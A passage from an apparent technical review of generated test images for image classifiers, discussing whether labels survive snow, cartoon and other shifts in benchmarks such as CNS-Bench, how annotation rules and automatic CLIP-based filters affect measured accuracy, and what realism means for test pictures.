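In their instructions to the people who labelled images for CNS-Bench, Dünkel and colleagues give the example of a ladybug with the right shape and size but no black dots, and suggest the answer "partly class". Some real ladybugs have no spots, so the label "ladybug" could be correct. But ImageNet also has a class for leaf beetles, many of which are round, shiny and plain. Without spots to help rule one out, a classifier that labels the image "leaf beetle" is not clearly wrong.

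Markings matter even more for closely related animals. The 100 classes in CNS-Bench include 15 dog breeds, the leopard and the snow leopard. If a generator makes a leopard's coat paler while adding snow, the image may fit the snow leopard label better. A style can also remove the colours or markings that distinguish two animals, even when the generator makes no error. For example, a pencil sketch removes the colour difference between two ImageNet hunting dogs of similar build, the grey Weimaraner and the rust-coloured vizsla.

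Generators also repaint animals that they should leave alone. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a study of classifiers that rely on backgrounds and other shortcuts, reports that InstructPix2Pix redrew the main object in 75–81% of edits in one trial, although many of the instructions concerned only the background or some other detail. A redrawn animal can still match its old label, depending on the task. New feathers do little harm if the task is to tell waterbirds from land birds, but new markings can turn one breed into another.

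A plush-toy lion is difficult for another reason: the style changes what the pictured object is, whereas a cartoon changes how the lion is drawn. In ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions, a toy counts as an example of its class, and Dünkel and colleagues took most of their ideas for styles from that collection. The label "lion" is correct if the test is meant to show whether a model recognises a lion's form in any material, but it is a false alarm if the model's job is to detect escaped animals at a safari park. A plush koala is harder to label because it also nearly fits ImageNet's "teddy bear" class.

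Sometimes the old label is correct, but so is another. ImageNet has a class "comic book", and a fox drawn in panels with speech bubbles fits it about as well as it fits "red fox". $A(x')$ then contains two names, but the test accepts only one. Dünkel and colleagues redrew images from 100 classes that don't include "comic book", but the classifiers they tested could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The team suggests that "comic book" answers may explain why many failures on cartoons appeared abruptly at scale 1.5. A benchmark could avoid the problem by accepting either name for such pictures.

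Fog can hide the animal completely. Dünkel and colleagues suggest this as a reason why fog lowered accuracy most in one of their comparisons, whereas they regard rain and snow more as disturbances of the picture. If a photograph shows a fox in dense fog, the label is true of the scene even if nobody can see the fox, because it was in front of the camera. A generated picture has no real scene behind it, so if fog covers the whole fox, only a labelled grey image is left. A redrawn photograph is somewhere in between, because the original did show a fox at that spot. These differences hardly matter for a recognition test, because a completely hidden fox gives the model nothing to recognise. The label is usable only while enough of the animal is visible for a person to name it.

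### The prompt, the people and the picture

Researchers could judge whether a label is correct by what they told the generator to draw, what people say about the result, or what the picture shows.

Using the instruction as the label costs nothing, works for every image and doesn't depend on an annotator's judgment. It could even settle ambiguous cases, such as whether a dog is meant to be a Weimaraner or a vizsla. But generators often fail to draw what the instruction describes. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) used generated pictures to test models that answer questions about images, and had the chat model GPT-4o check whether each picture showed its intended label. GPT-4o rejected 16,992 of 78,872 pictures, or about 22%. Another check found 12,207 pictures with the label written on them as text, and such pictures may not show the labelled object.

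In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) used an older generator, the generative adversarial network BigGAN, to make pictures of ImageNet classes. Here, too, people rejected many of the pictures. In a typical experiment, judges saw 192 of them before the team made any alterations and rejected 53, more than a quarter, because they did not show the intended class. The classifier under test had already assigned all of these pictures to the intended class. A label can therefore be wrong even when the classifier's answer matches the class requested from the generator.

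It seems fair to use human judgement as the standard, because ImageNet's own labels rest on majority votes and classifiers learned from those labels. It also sets a reasonable limit on difficulty, since a model that fails to name an animal people cannot name either has not shown a special weakness. But people can be wrong about facts, and most have never heard of a vizsla, which is a breed of dog. Riccio and Tonella's definition of validity refers to experts in the domain, but their study recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The two people who judged each picture of a house number disagreed about 24–32% of the pictures, depending on the tool. Many of these pictures were small and blurred, and some included neighbouring digits.

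In principle, what the picture shows is the better standard for a label, because the classifier receives only the picture. Dunn and colleagues come close to this standard when they say that a classifier should be right about images that are "unambiguously of a certain class", whether or not they look like photographs. No instrument can determine this from the pixels, so somebody still has to look. It is sensible to treat human judgement as an imperfect measurement of what the picture shows, and the instruction as a guess that needs checking. Because people can misjudge a picture, their vote can be worth overruling. If four of five people call a sketched vizsla a Weimaraner, they are wrong, unless the sketch could show either dog, in which case neither label is safe to use.

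### How researchers ask people

The results depend on the question, the answers on offer and the rule for combining several people's answers.

| Study | Judges per image | Answers on offer | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn and colleagues | 5 | The class; something else; unclear; nothing meaningful | Majority decides |
| Riccio and Tonella | 2 | For digits, any digit or "not a digit"; for ImageNet, the expected class, the classifier's answer, another object or no object | Drop images on which the judges disagree |
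| Maryam and colleagues | 2 | Similar, with more ImageNet classes and a separate set of options for small photographs | Drop images on which the judges disagree |
| Dünkel and colleagues | 2 | Class; partly class; not class | One "not class" rejects; otherwise one "class" accepts |

Riccio and Tonella used 220 online workers, and Maryam and colleagues used 364. Both teams admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95% and put a picture with an obvious answer into every survey to catch inattentive workers. Dünkel and colleagues gave 14 graduate students detailed instructions. Under these instructions, a fox that anyone would recognise at first glance is "class", and a supposed saxophone that nobody could recognise as one is "not class". "Partly class" is for pictures that seem to fit the label but leave the annotator unsure, or that lack some of the important features. The instructions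 also told the students not to judge whether the picture looks realistic.

Suppose one person accepts an image of a fox half buried in snow, and another says it is clearly not a fox. Under the rule in CNS-Bench, the image is out of class. Riccio and Tonella's rule leaves an image out of the count if its two judges disagree, which removes many of the borderline images that a severe style or weather change tends to produce. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the percentages then cover only the images that were easier to judge.

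The middle option in CNS-Bench creates another asymmetry. An image counts as in class if one student says "class" and the other "partly class", but as neither in class nor out of class if both say "partly class". Such choices can change a result considerably, as *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) shows for a related task. This study of models that grade image edits added visual cues, such as an inset, to the edited pictures and asked people whether each addition had changed the underlying edit ("No", "Slightly" or "Yes"). The inset failed in 2 of 30 cases when only "Yes" counted as a failure, and in 11 when "Slightly" counted too.

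How the question is asked also matters. Riccio and Tonella's workers chose a digit from a list, much as a classifier does. The students who labelled CNS-Bench saw the class name above the picture and first looked at a real ImageNet photograph of that class. They often saw several versions of the same generated scene in a row, with different amounts of snow or cartoon style. They could also look the class up online, which helps with an unfamiliar breed. Someone who knows that a snow-covered picture should contain a fox, and has just seen the same scene with less snow, will find the fox more easily than someone who has to name the animal unaided. The students' answers therefore show whether a picture is consistent with its label, which is a weaker condition than whether someone could work out the label from the picture.

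### How many labels survive stronger shifts

Dünkel and colleagues used this procedure to count how many pictures stayed in class as the shift grew stronger. They generated 20 series of pictures for each of the 100 classes in snow and another 20 in cartoon style, which gave 4,000 pictures at each scale. They removed a series if its unshifted picture matched the class name poorly or if a classifier mislabelled that picture, which left 2,966 pictures at each scale. The counts therefore measure how often the sliders changed a picture's class, and they exclude most cases where the generator had failed to draw the class before any shift.

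To save work, the team accepted a picture automatically if a strong classifier and at least one of three others predicted the right class, and if the CLIP similarity between the picture and the class name was high enough. The students looked only at the remaining pictures.

| Scale | Accepted automatically | Shown to people | Accepted by people | Total in class | Share of 2,966 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
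| 0.5 | 2,929 | 37 | 26 | 2,955 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 2,813 | 153 | 93 | 2,906 | 98.0% |
| 1.5 | 2,479 | 487 | 261 | 2,740 | 92.4% |
| 2 | 2,143 | 823 | 355 | 2,498 | 84.2% |
| 2.5 | 1,729 | 1,237 | 381 | 2,110 | 71.1% |

Up to scale 1, hardly any labels fail. After that the losses grow with every step, with 388 pictures lost in the last step, from 2 to 2.5. The students also accepted a smaller share of the hard cases at stronger settings, from 26 of the 37 they saw at the mildest to fewer than a third of the 1,237 at the strongest.

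The figure of 71% could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because classifiers alone approved 1,729 of the 2,110 accepted pictures, and the judges in Dunn and colleagues' study rejected many pictures that a classifier had got "right". CNS-Bench used a stricter check by requiring several models to agree, but those models could share the same flaws, such as relying on the background. The figure may also be too low as an estimate of correct labels, because the other 29% includes pictures that both students called "partly class", such as a ladybug without spots, and some of those labels may be correct.

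Dunn and colleagues examined whether limiting the strength of the change could replace human checking. They found the usual trade-off, in which stricter limits keep more labels correct but rule out large changes. They conclude that researchers can avoid all label errors only by having people label the pictures or by using only changes that cannot affect the class, which is very restrictive.

A newer experiment suggests that the starting picture matters too. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, blended generated pictures of one class with a rival class until a classifier changed its answer. Before blending, they moved the code $w$ from which the generator draws a picture towards the average code $\bar{w}$:

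$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi(w - \bar{w})$$

At $\psi = 1$ the code is unchanged, and smaller values give more typical but less varied pictures. With handwritten digits, people accepted 11 of 25 results as plausible examples of their class at $\psi = 1$ and 20 of 25 at $\psi = 0.6$. With small photographs of animals and vehicles, the number rose only from 13 to 17 of 25, which could easily be chance. The team calls this measure validity, although it is closer to label preservation. The team's edits deliberately push a picture towards another class, so the rates do not carry over to snow or cartoons. But a pattern like the one for digits is plausible for foxes too, because a picture that clearly shows a typical fox can probably take more snow before its label becomes doubtful. A benchmark made only of typical foxes would have more reliable labels but would reveal less about how models handle unusual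 foxes.

The counts from CNS-Bench combine the snow and cartoon shifts, so they do not show which of the two makes more labels wrong. The benchmark has 12 other shifts, including fog, which can hide the animal, and the plush-toy and sculpture styles, which change what the object is. Dünkel and colleagues did not collect labels by severity for any of these 12. They later asked people to check 300 random images from the finished benchmark, but that is only about 21 for each of the 14 shifts, too few to tell whether labels stay correct as often in fog as in snow.

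## How wrong labels distort the score, and how filters remove them

When a redrawn image no longer shows its class, a correct answer can look like a failure. How far such images distort a score depends on three numbers: the share $p$ of out-of-class images in the test set, the classifier's accuracy $a$ on the other, good images, and the share $b$ of the out-of-class images to which it still gives the old label. The test then reports an accuracy of

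$$(1-p)a + pb$$

which is lower than the true figure, $a$, by $p(a-b)$.

Take 1,000 snow scenes labelled "red fox", 50 of which show another animal or no animal at all. Suppose the classifier recognises 95% of the red foxes and never gives that name to anything in the other 50 pictures. Its measured accuracy is 90.25%, about five points too low. That may seem tolerable, but the label errors all end up among the apparent failures, where they make up a share of

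$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

With $p$ = 5%, $a$ = 95% and $b$ = 0, this comes to 0.05 / 0.0975, or 51%. A researcher who looks through the failures to learn what confuses the classifier would be studying the generator's mistakes about half the time. The share also rises as classifiers improve. At 99% accuracy on the good images, label errors make up 84% of the apparent failures, so images good enough for testing an older model may be of little use for testing a better one.

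In practice $b$ is seldom zero. A classifier that relies on backgrounds may label any animal in a snowy meadow "red fox", including a fox that the generator has turned into an Arctic fox, and the test counts this as correct. Suppose a fifth of the images are out of class. Classifier A gets 95% of the good images right and never gives the old label to a bad one. Classifier B gets 93% of the good images right but gives the old label to 40% of the bad ones. A scores 76.0% and B scores 82.4%, although A is the better classifier.

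Wrong labels can also imitate the very effect that the test should measure, because they become more common as the shift gets stronger. If all the unshifted images are good, the measured accuracy drop at severity $s$ is

$$(a_0 - a_s) + p_s(a_s - b_s)$$

where only the first bracket is a real loss. Imagine a classifier that neither snow nor cartoon style affects, with an accuracy of 95% at every strength. In the labelled images from CNS-Bench, the share that did not clearly show their class grew from 2% at scale 1 to 29% at scale 2.5. If all those labels were wrong and $b$ were zero, the classifier would seem to lose 2 points at scale 1 and 27 points at scale 2.5. Some of the labels were merely doubtful, so the actual distortion would be smaller, but it would still look like a classifier that breaks down in heavy snow.

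### Searching for failures

Test generators that alter a picture until the classifier seems to fail report only the apparent failures, so the second formula gives the share of wrong labels among all the pictures they report. If 5% of the candidate pictures are wrongly labelled, wrong labels can make up 51% of the reported failures, even if the search picks its candidates at random.

A directed search can do worse, as the one by Maryam and colleagues illustrates. They ran it with three types of generator: a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses pictures into short codes and learns to rebuild them; a generative adversarial network (GAN); and Stable Diffusion 1.5, which they fine-tuned for each task. The five tasks covered handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the ImageNet classes "teddy bear" and "pizza".

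For each task, a generator drew 100 starting pictures, and the team kept those that the classifier got right. The search then made 25 variations of each picture's code $z$ by adding random noise:

$$z' = z + \delta\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\delta$ the step size. The generator turned the 25 codes into pictures, and the search gave each picture $x$ a score:

$$\mathrm{fitness}(x) = \sigma_y(x) - \max_{i \ne y}\sigma_i(x)$$

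In this formula, $\sigma_y(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in the expected class $y$, and the second term is its highest confidence in any other class. The search kept the ten pictures with the lowest scores, combined pairs of their codes, added new noise and started the next round. If a round brought no improvement, the step size doubled. The search stopped after 250 rounds, or earlier if a score fell below zero, which means the classifier was more confident in another class than in $y$.

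The score does not depend on what the picture shows, so drawing something else is a reliable way to lower it. As a teddy bear gradually turns into a different toy, a good classifier becomes less confident that it is a teddy bear, and this counts as progress in the search. To keep the object from changing class, Maryam and colleagues relied on the text prompt and restricted the codes to the range of values they had observed for each generator.

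The team's 364 judges then looked at the apparent failures, with these results for Stable Diffusion:

| Task | Step size | Apparent failures | Judged valid | Valid and label preserved | Share of valid images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Small | 44 | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| | Large | 87 | 35 | 12 | 34% |
| House numbers | Small | 66 | 26 | 15 | 58% |
| | Large | 95 | 22 | 4 | 18% |
| Small photographs | Small | 78 | 47 | 29 | 62% |
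| | Large | 87 | 54 | 37 | 69% |
| Teddy bear | Small | 86 | 79 | 39 | 49% |
| | Large | 87 | 82 | 46 | 56% |
| Pizza | Small | 71 | 70 | 65 | 93% |
| | Large | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

With house numbers and the larger step, the search appeared to succeed from all 95 starting pictures, but people confirmed only four of the results as clear pictures of the original digit. For teddy bears, more than 90% of the apparent failures were valid, but only about half of the valid ones still showed a teddy bear. Pizza did much better, possibly because few things look similar to a pizza, while other toys and real bears look similar to a teddy bear.

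The other generators did not solve the problem. With the GAN, only 32–37% of the valid teddy bears and 47–51% of the valid pizzas kept their label. The VAE kept more labels, 64–82% for teddy bears and 75–91% for pizzas, but its pictures were so poor that the classifier recognised only 14 of its 100 starting teddy bears and 25 of its 100 starting pizzas.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence across the generators that the larger step harmed the labels, and it made the search much faster. With Stable Diffusion, finding a failure on a teddy bear took an average of 48 rounds, or about 1,200 pictures, at the smaller step and seven rounds at the larger one. But for house numbers, the share of preserved labels fell from 58% to 18% with the larger step. Merabishvili and colleagues found that searching by blending two codes exposed more faults and produced more valid pictures than random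 variation did.

None of these searches was for snow or cartoon images, but any benchmark that selects images because a model fails on them has the same weakness. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that generates pictures with unusual contents, such as a chair with five legs, along with questions about them, and discards every question that a multimodal model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, answers correctly. The team points out that this step shows a question is difficult but not that it is valid, since the model's answer may differ from the expected one because the edit failed or the expected answer is wrong. People therefore review every remaining item and can correct the answer or have a faulty part of the picture redrawn. Weissl and colleagues, who search with a diffusion model, also want someone to check what their generated pictures show before anyone retrains a classifier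 on them.

Reviewing only the failures is an efficient use of people's time. If a classifier gets 90% of the images right, reviewers have to look at the other 10%, and once they have removed the wrong labels, the measured accuracy is

$$\frac{(1-p)a + pb}{(1-p) + pb}$$

which equals $a$ when $b$ is zero. The bad images that the classifier "got right" remain, so classifiers that rely on backgrounds keep some of their advantage. The saving also shrinks when many models take the test, because each of them fails on different images. For CNS-Bench, which tests more than 40 classifiers, Dünkel and colleagues needed an automatic filter.

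### Filters that compare pictures and words

A simple automatic check tests whether a picture resembles the generator's or classifier's training data. It can catch scrawls and blurs, but it does little to catch wrong labels. Riccio and Tonella found that such validators accept the pictures from generative models, which is unsurprising because those models learn to imitate the same data. A house number 5 redrawn as a neat 1 still looks like a typical house number, so a useful filter has to check the class.

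CLIP's matching score offers a way to do that. It is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, one for the picture and one for the sentence. For an image $I_k$ at scale $k$, the filter computes

$$\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{text}} = \cos\big(\mathrm{CLIP_{img}}(I_k),\ \mathrm{CLIP_{text}}(p)\big)$$

where $p$ is now the sentence "A picture of a red fox", not the share of bad images. If the value falls below a threshold, the filter discards the picture. But a low value has two possible causes. The fox may have disappeared, or it may still be there and hard to recognise, which is exactly the sort of picture that a robustness test needs.

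A second kind of check compares the shifted picture with the unshifted one it came from:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{feat}} = \cos(\mathcal{F}_0, \mathcal{F}_k)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_0$ and $\mathcal{F}_k$ are lists of numbers that an image model computes for the two pictures. This check doesn't depend on how well CLIP matches the words "red fox" to pictures, which helps when CLIP has learned a class poorly. Its weakness is that heavy snow makes the two pictures less alike even if the fox is untouched.

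Dünkel and colleagues combine four checks. Two compare the picture with text, first with "A picture of a red fox" and then with the same sentence with the shift named. The other two compare it with the unshifted picture, once using CLIP and once using DINOv2, a model that learned from images without any text. The filter discards a picture only if it fails at least two of the four checks, so one mistaken check is not enough to remove a good image. The team set each check's threshold to catch more than 90% of the out-of-class images in their labelled collection.

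| Filter | Out-of-class images removed | Good images removed | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text similarity | 90% | 36% | 65% |
| CNS-Bench, two of four checks | 88% | 12% | 88% |

The two filters are almost equally good at catching bad images, but the CLIP filter also throws away three times as many good ones.

### What a filter costs

If a filter removes a share $t$ of the bad images and a share $f$ of the good ones, the share of bad images that remains is

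$$p' = \frac{p(1-t)}{p(1-t) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 images are out of class, so $p$ is 20%. The CLIP filter leaves 20 bad images and 512 good ones, and the CNS-Bench filter leaves 24 bad and 704 good. With either filter, fewer than 4% of the remaining labels are wrong, so that figure alone shows little difference between them.

The two filters differ in how many good images they discard, 288 for one and 96 for the other. These images are unlikely to be a random selection. To see how that can affect a score, suppose that 500 of the 800 good images are easy and the classifier labels 98% of them correctly, while the other 300 are hard and it labels 70% of them correctly. Suppose also that each filter discards five hard good images for every easy one, and that the classifier never gives a bad image its old label.

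| | Good images kept | Bad images kept | Share bad | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 800 | 200 | 20% | 70.0% |
| CLIP filter | 512 | 20 | 3.8% | 91.2% |
| CNS-Bench filter | 704 | 24 | 3.3% | 86.3% |
| Perfect filter | 800 | 0 | 0% | 87.5% |

Without a filter, the classifier looks much worse than it is. The CLIP filter makes it look better than it is, because the filter keeps only 60 of the 300 hard images. The CNS-Bench filter gives a score close to the true one, partly because removing some hard images raises the score while keeping some bad images lowers it.

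Even these fairly clean sets are poorly suited to studying individual failures, because in this example label errors still make up 43% of the apparent failures after CLIP filtering and 24% after the CNS-Bench filter.

The split between easy and hard images is invented, but Dünkel and colleagues found the same pattern with real models. They tested ResNet-50 on their labelled snow and cartoon images and on three other versions of the set. Accuracy was far lower on the unfiltered version than on the labelled images. After CLIP filtering, accuracy fell less as severity increased than it did on the labelled images, and with their own filter the accuracy curve was close to the labelled one. For a benchmark, this is stronger evidence than the removal rates, because accuracy is what a benchmark reports.

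The finished benchmark contains 192,168 of the 420,000 images that the team generated. The team discarded so many because it kept a series of six images only if all six passed the filter. If a fox disappeared at scale 2.5, for example, the team also removed the milder versions of that image. Every scale therefore contains the same starting scenes, which makes the scales comparable, but the remaining scenes are those whose subjects stay most visible in heavy snow.

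In the team's final check of 300 random images from the finished set, people found three (1%) that were out of class. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%. It probably also varies with severity. A sixth of the benchmark is unshifted pictures, so only about 50 of the 300 would have come from the strongest scale. If all three errors were among those 50, the error rate at that scale would be about 6%.

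Still, a 1% rate of wrong labels is low enough for comparing average scores. ResNet-50 gets 85% of the benchmark's images right, so wrong labels could account for only about one in fifteen of its apparent failures. But people checked only images that had passed the filter, so their check couldn't measure how many good images the filter had removed. A filter that kept only easily recognised images would have done just as well on this check.

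### Other models as judges

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, filter out wrong labels while they search for harder images. They start with a real test photograph and use a generator to change its style in small steps, each of which makes the classifier under test less likely to give the right answer. After every step, three other models classify the image: CLIP, another image-and-text model called CoCa, and a classifier trained to resist manipulated images. If the majority label is no longer the original one, the search returns to the previous version and stops. The three models are foundation models, large models trained on broad data that others can reuse, and are used here in place of human checkers.

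The score compares accuracy on the altered images (PA) with standard accuracy (SA):

$$\mathrm{FMR} = \frac{\mathrm{PA}}{\mathrm{SA}} \times 100\%$$

ResNet-50, for example, gets 76.3% of the ordinary ImageNet photographs right and 30.6% of the altered ones, which gives a score of 40%. The voting prevents the search from redrawing a teddy bear as something else, as long as the judges detect the change. If two of the judges still give the old label to a picture that has changed class, the tested classifier's correct answer counts as an error, and the search can exploit this.

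A filter that is too strict can also distort a score. Zhang and colleagues tested this on nine broad ImageNet categories, using CLIP as the filter and altering the pictures in larger steps. At the first attempt, CLIP rejected 52% of the altered primates but only about 5% of the dogs. A ResNet-18 classifier then scored 62% on primates and 18% on dogs. The team thinks this happened because CLIP could recognise only the easy primates, so the harder ones were removed. With much smaller steps, every picture had an altered version that CLIP accepted, and the classifier's score on primates fell to 27%. The step size itself may explain part of this change. Even so, the first result alone could have suggested that the classifier was unusually robust on primates.

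Zhang and colleagues accept that relying on foundation models introduces a bias, but argue that it is preferable to the bias of a fixed dataset. Their proof treats each dataset as giving an estimate of the true distribution's mean with a random error:

$$\hat\mu_i = \mu + \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim N(0, I)$$

A foundation model learns from many datasets, so the datasets' errors partly cancel and its estimate varies less. This assumes the errors are independent and average to zero. If most web collections contain few primates in unusual styles, they share an error, and combining more of them doesn't remove it. This may well explain the blocked primates.

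Newer multimodal models can filter images by answering a direct question about whether each picture shows what it should. *VisionFoundry* (2026), which generates pictures for training such models, reports a human audit of one of these filters. People found 109 of 140 candidate images correct and 31 wrong. The filter accepted one of the wrong images and rejected ten of the correct ones, so it removed 97% of the bad images and 9% of the good. Both figures are better than those of the CNS-Bench filter, but the comparison is loose. The images came from a different task without graded snow or cartoon style, and with only 31 wrong images, the true acceptance rate for bad ones could be as high as about 17%. Such a filter is also most likely to mistake an object that is hard to recognise for one that is missing when the shift is severe.

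A judge is more useful if it gives a confidence level with each decision. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025) estimates this confidence for generated images by combining a judge's answers to several differently worded prompts. A judge is well calibrated if, for instance, it is correct on about 90% of the images to which it assigns 90% confidence. Researchers could then accept the high-confidence decisions and have people check the rest.

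### Sending the doubtful images to people

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind, HiL-TV, and tests it on weather edits from industry. The partner company inspects power lines with a model that looks for defects such as cracked insulators. The company had photographs from South Korea and wanted to know how the model would cope with Canadian weather. It used InstructPix2Pix to make separate rain, fog and snow versions of 847 photographs, each at three strengths, which gave 7,623 images.

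Two trained labellers compared the edited images with the originals, and the team dropped any image the two disagreed on. Experts from the company then checked whether each defect in the remaining images was still visible and whether the edit had introduced new ones. Only 54.2% of the 6,493 images passed. The labellers also rejected images for blur, strange colours and unnatural lighting, so this figure doesn't measure label preservation alone. Without the filtering, nearly half the images in the test set would have been unsuitable.

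HiL-TV starts with a small portion of the image pairs, which people have already labelled. For every pair of original and edited images, it computes 13 measures of similarity. Some compare pixels, and others compare features from a neural network, much as the CNS-Bench filter does. A simple classifier learns from the labelled pairs which combinations of values indicate a valid edit. It then labels the other pairs for which its confidence exceeds a threshold. People label a batch of the remaining pairs, the classifier learns from them, and the cycle repeats until no pairs are left.

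On the power-line images, this approach reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the images, and 99% when they labelled 43%. These figures treat every human label as correct, so the error rates on the images that the classifier classified alone were about 5% and 2%. These results are among the best from the 720 configurations the team tried on each dataset, so anyone who has to choose the settings in advance should expect slightly worse results.

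A second dataset, made up of 1,574 tiny photographs with computed changes such as frost and altered contrast, was harder, and reaching 96% took human labels for 48.8% of the images. The cosine similarity of neural features correlated with validity at 0.78 on the power-line images but at 0.01 on the tiny photographs. A similarity threshold that works on one collection may therefore be useless on another. This is a reason for caution about CNS-Bench, where the team calibrated its filter on snow and cartoons and then used it for 12 other shifts.

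Ghobari and colleagues also compared HiL-TV with two validators that each rely on a single measure. With the same amount of human labelling, using all 13 measures raised accuracy by an average of 4.6% over one validator and 15% over the other. Letting people label the doubtful cases added another 7.5%.

### When the filter resembles the tested model

A filter built from CLIP tends to discard the images that CLIP finds hard. If CLIP is also one of the tested models, the filter has removed some of its failures before the test begins. For any model, the accuracy on the good images that a filter keeps is

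$$a_{\mathrm{kept}} = a \cdot \frac{P(\text{kept} \mid \text{right answer})}{P(\text{kept})}$$

If the filter is equally likely to keep an image whether or not the model gets it right, the fraction is 1 and the accuracy doesn't change. If the filter is more likely to keep images that the model gets right, the accuracy goes up.

Suppose two models each get 80% of the good images right, and a filter discards 12% of those images, as the one in CNS-Bench does. Model A resembles the filter, so the filter keeps 95% of the images A gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. Model B does not resemble the filter, which keeps 88% of the images B gets right and 88% of those it gets wrong. After filtering, A scores 86% and B still scores 80%, a six-point gap caused entirely by the filter.

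Dünkel and colleagues saw part of this problem and left classifiers trained on ImageNet out of the filter, since most of the models they test are such classifiers. But they also test several versions of CLIP and DINOv2, which make up the filter. Comparisons between these and the other models are less reliable than comparisons among ordinary classifiers. The two-of-four rule probably reduces the advantage without removing it, because three of the four checks use CLIP.

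The same models also helped to produce the labels the team used to test the filter. The team accepted a picture without human review only if DINOv2, the strong classifier, recognised it, and CLIP supplied the similarity check. If a bad picture passed both models and one of the other classifiers, the filter would probably accept it too, and the reported error rates would not include the mistake. The generator may share some of these weaknesses, since Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with the same type of text encoder as CLIP. It could draw a poor version of an animal that CLIP then accepts as typical.

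Selecting items that a model failed can have the opposite effect. SABRE contains only items that Gemini 3.5 Flash failed, and Lan and colleagues test six models on it, including a Gemini 3.5 model. That model scored 0% on pictures with an unexpected object in a familiar scene, while the best of the other models scored 10%. It ranked fourth of six across all four parts of the benchmark, so the results don't clearly show an overall penalty.

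One remedy is to use a judge from another family of models. *VRIQ* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both to draft reference descriptions of its pictures and to judge whether other models' descriptions were correct. Because the same biases could affect both steps, the researchers added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge. They also compared GPT-5.2's verdicts on 1,045 descriptions with people's, and 92.8% matched. A judge from another company can still share training data and mistakes with the tested model, so a comparison with people is still necessary.

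For a filter, that comparison should include the images it discarded. People could label a random sample of them, and the researchers could then run every tested model on the good ones. In the example with models A and B, A would get a third of these images right and B would get 80%, which would show the filter's bias toward A.

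## What realism means and how it is judged

A perfect label filter would keep only pictures that still show a red fox, but the fox might have five legs and the snow might look like cotton wool. Realism is harder to check than the label, partly because researchers use "realism" to mean at least four different properties.

### Four kinds of realism

An image looks realistic if people take it for a real picture. A set of images is statistically close to a set of real ones if both have similar features in similar proportions. A scene is physically plausible if it could occur in the world. An image has a realistic effect if the tested model responds to it as it would to a real picture of the same thing.

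An image can have one of these properties without the others. Good cartoons of foxes don't look like photographs and show animals that could not exist, but as a set they can be statistically close to the cartoons that people draw. A generated image of a street in a blizzard may look real at a glance even though it shows dry tyre tracks that the falling snow would have covered. A thousand copies of one fox photograph all look real, but as a set they lack the variety of real fox photographs. If someone alters a photograph with noise that is too faint to see but designed to mislead a particular classifier, the photograph still looks real, but the classifier no longer responds to it as it would to an unaltered one.

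The effect on the model matters most for predicting how a classifier will do on real winter photographs, and the other three properties are only indirect evidence of it. Checking that effect directly requires real pictures with the same shift, such as the scanner images that Stammel and colleagues used or the weather photographs that Dünkel and colleagues compared with their generated scenes. Without such pictures, researchers have to rely on the indirect evidence.

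### Whether a test needs realistic pictures

Dunn and colleagues argue that a test image doesn't have to be photorealistic, because people should be able to trust a classifier on any picture that unambiguously shows a certain class. In one example, the generator darkens the sky over a volcano, adds an eruption and some rocks, and slightly alters the texture of the trees. The classifier labels the result "goldfish". If most of five human judges still see a volcano, the classifier is wrong, however artificial the picture looks. Their agreement also shows that the picture contains enough information for the right answer.

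This establishes that the classifier has a weakness, but not that the weakness matters in use. The error rate in use is

$$R = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) \notin A(x)]$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability that picture $x$ turns up, and the second factor is 1 if the classifier's answer is not among the correct class names $A(x)$ and 0 otherwise. A picture that no camera would ever take has a $P(x)$ of practically zero. A researcher could collect a million failures on such pictures and learn almost nothing about $R$.

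Dunn and colleagues want to test changes that "might plausibly be encountered at deployment". They criticise the usual tests with small pixel changes because most of the resulting pictures are very unlikely to occur. The same objection applies to an artificial-looking volcano. One could reply that the change itself is plausible, since skies do darken, even if the generator renders it imperfectly. That reply works only if the classifier fails because of the dark sky rather than the way the generator renders it.

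The experiment rules out part of this worry, because the classifier had to classify each generated picture correctly before the search altered it. The generator's ordinary flaws were not enough to cause the error, though the search could have made them worse. When the search changed only the parts of the generator that control fine detail, an average change of 7.4 units misled an ordinary ResNet-50, while a version trained to resist pixel noise withstood changes of up to 141 units on average. Some of the ordinary classifier's failures may therefore closely resemble the pixel noise that the team considers implausible.

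*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* takes the opposite position, treating both realism and faithfulness to the original picture as essential for test data. It argues that the unrealistic images of older simulators and style-transfer methods make test results unreliable. The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they suit different purposes. An unambiguous label is enough for finding weaknesses that developers might want to investigate, but predicting how often a system will fail in winter requires pictures that resemble the winter conditions it will meet.

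### Asking people

Baresi and colleagues had people rate the realism of driving scenes on a scale from 1 (not realistic) to 5 (very realistic). The survey used 90 pictures: 18 real photographs, 18 images from a driving simulator, and 18 from each of three methods that edit the simulator's images with a diffusion model. The three methods are instruction editing with InstructPix2Pix, inpainting that protects the road, and inpainting with a second pass.

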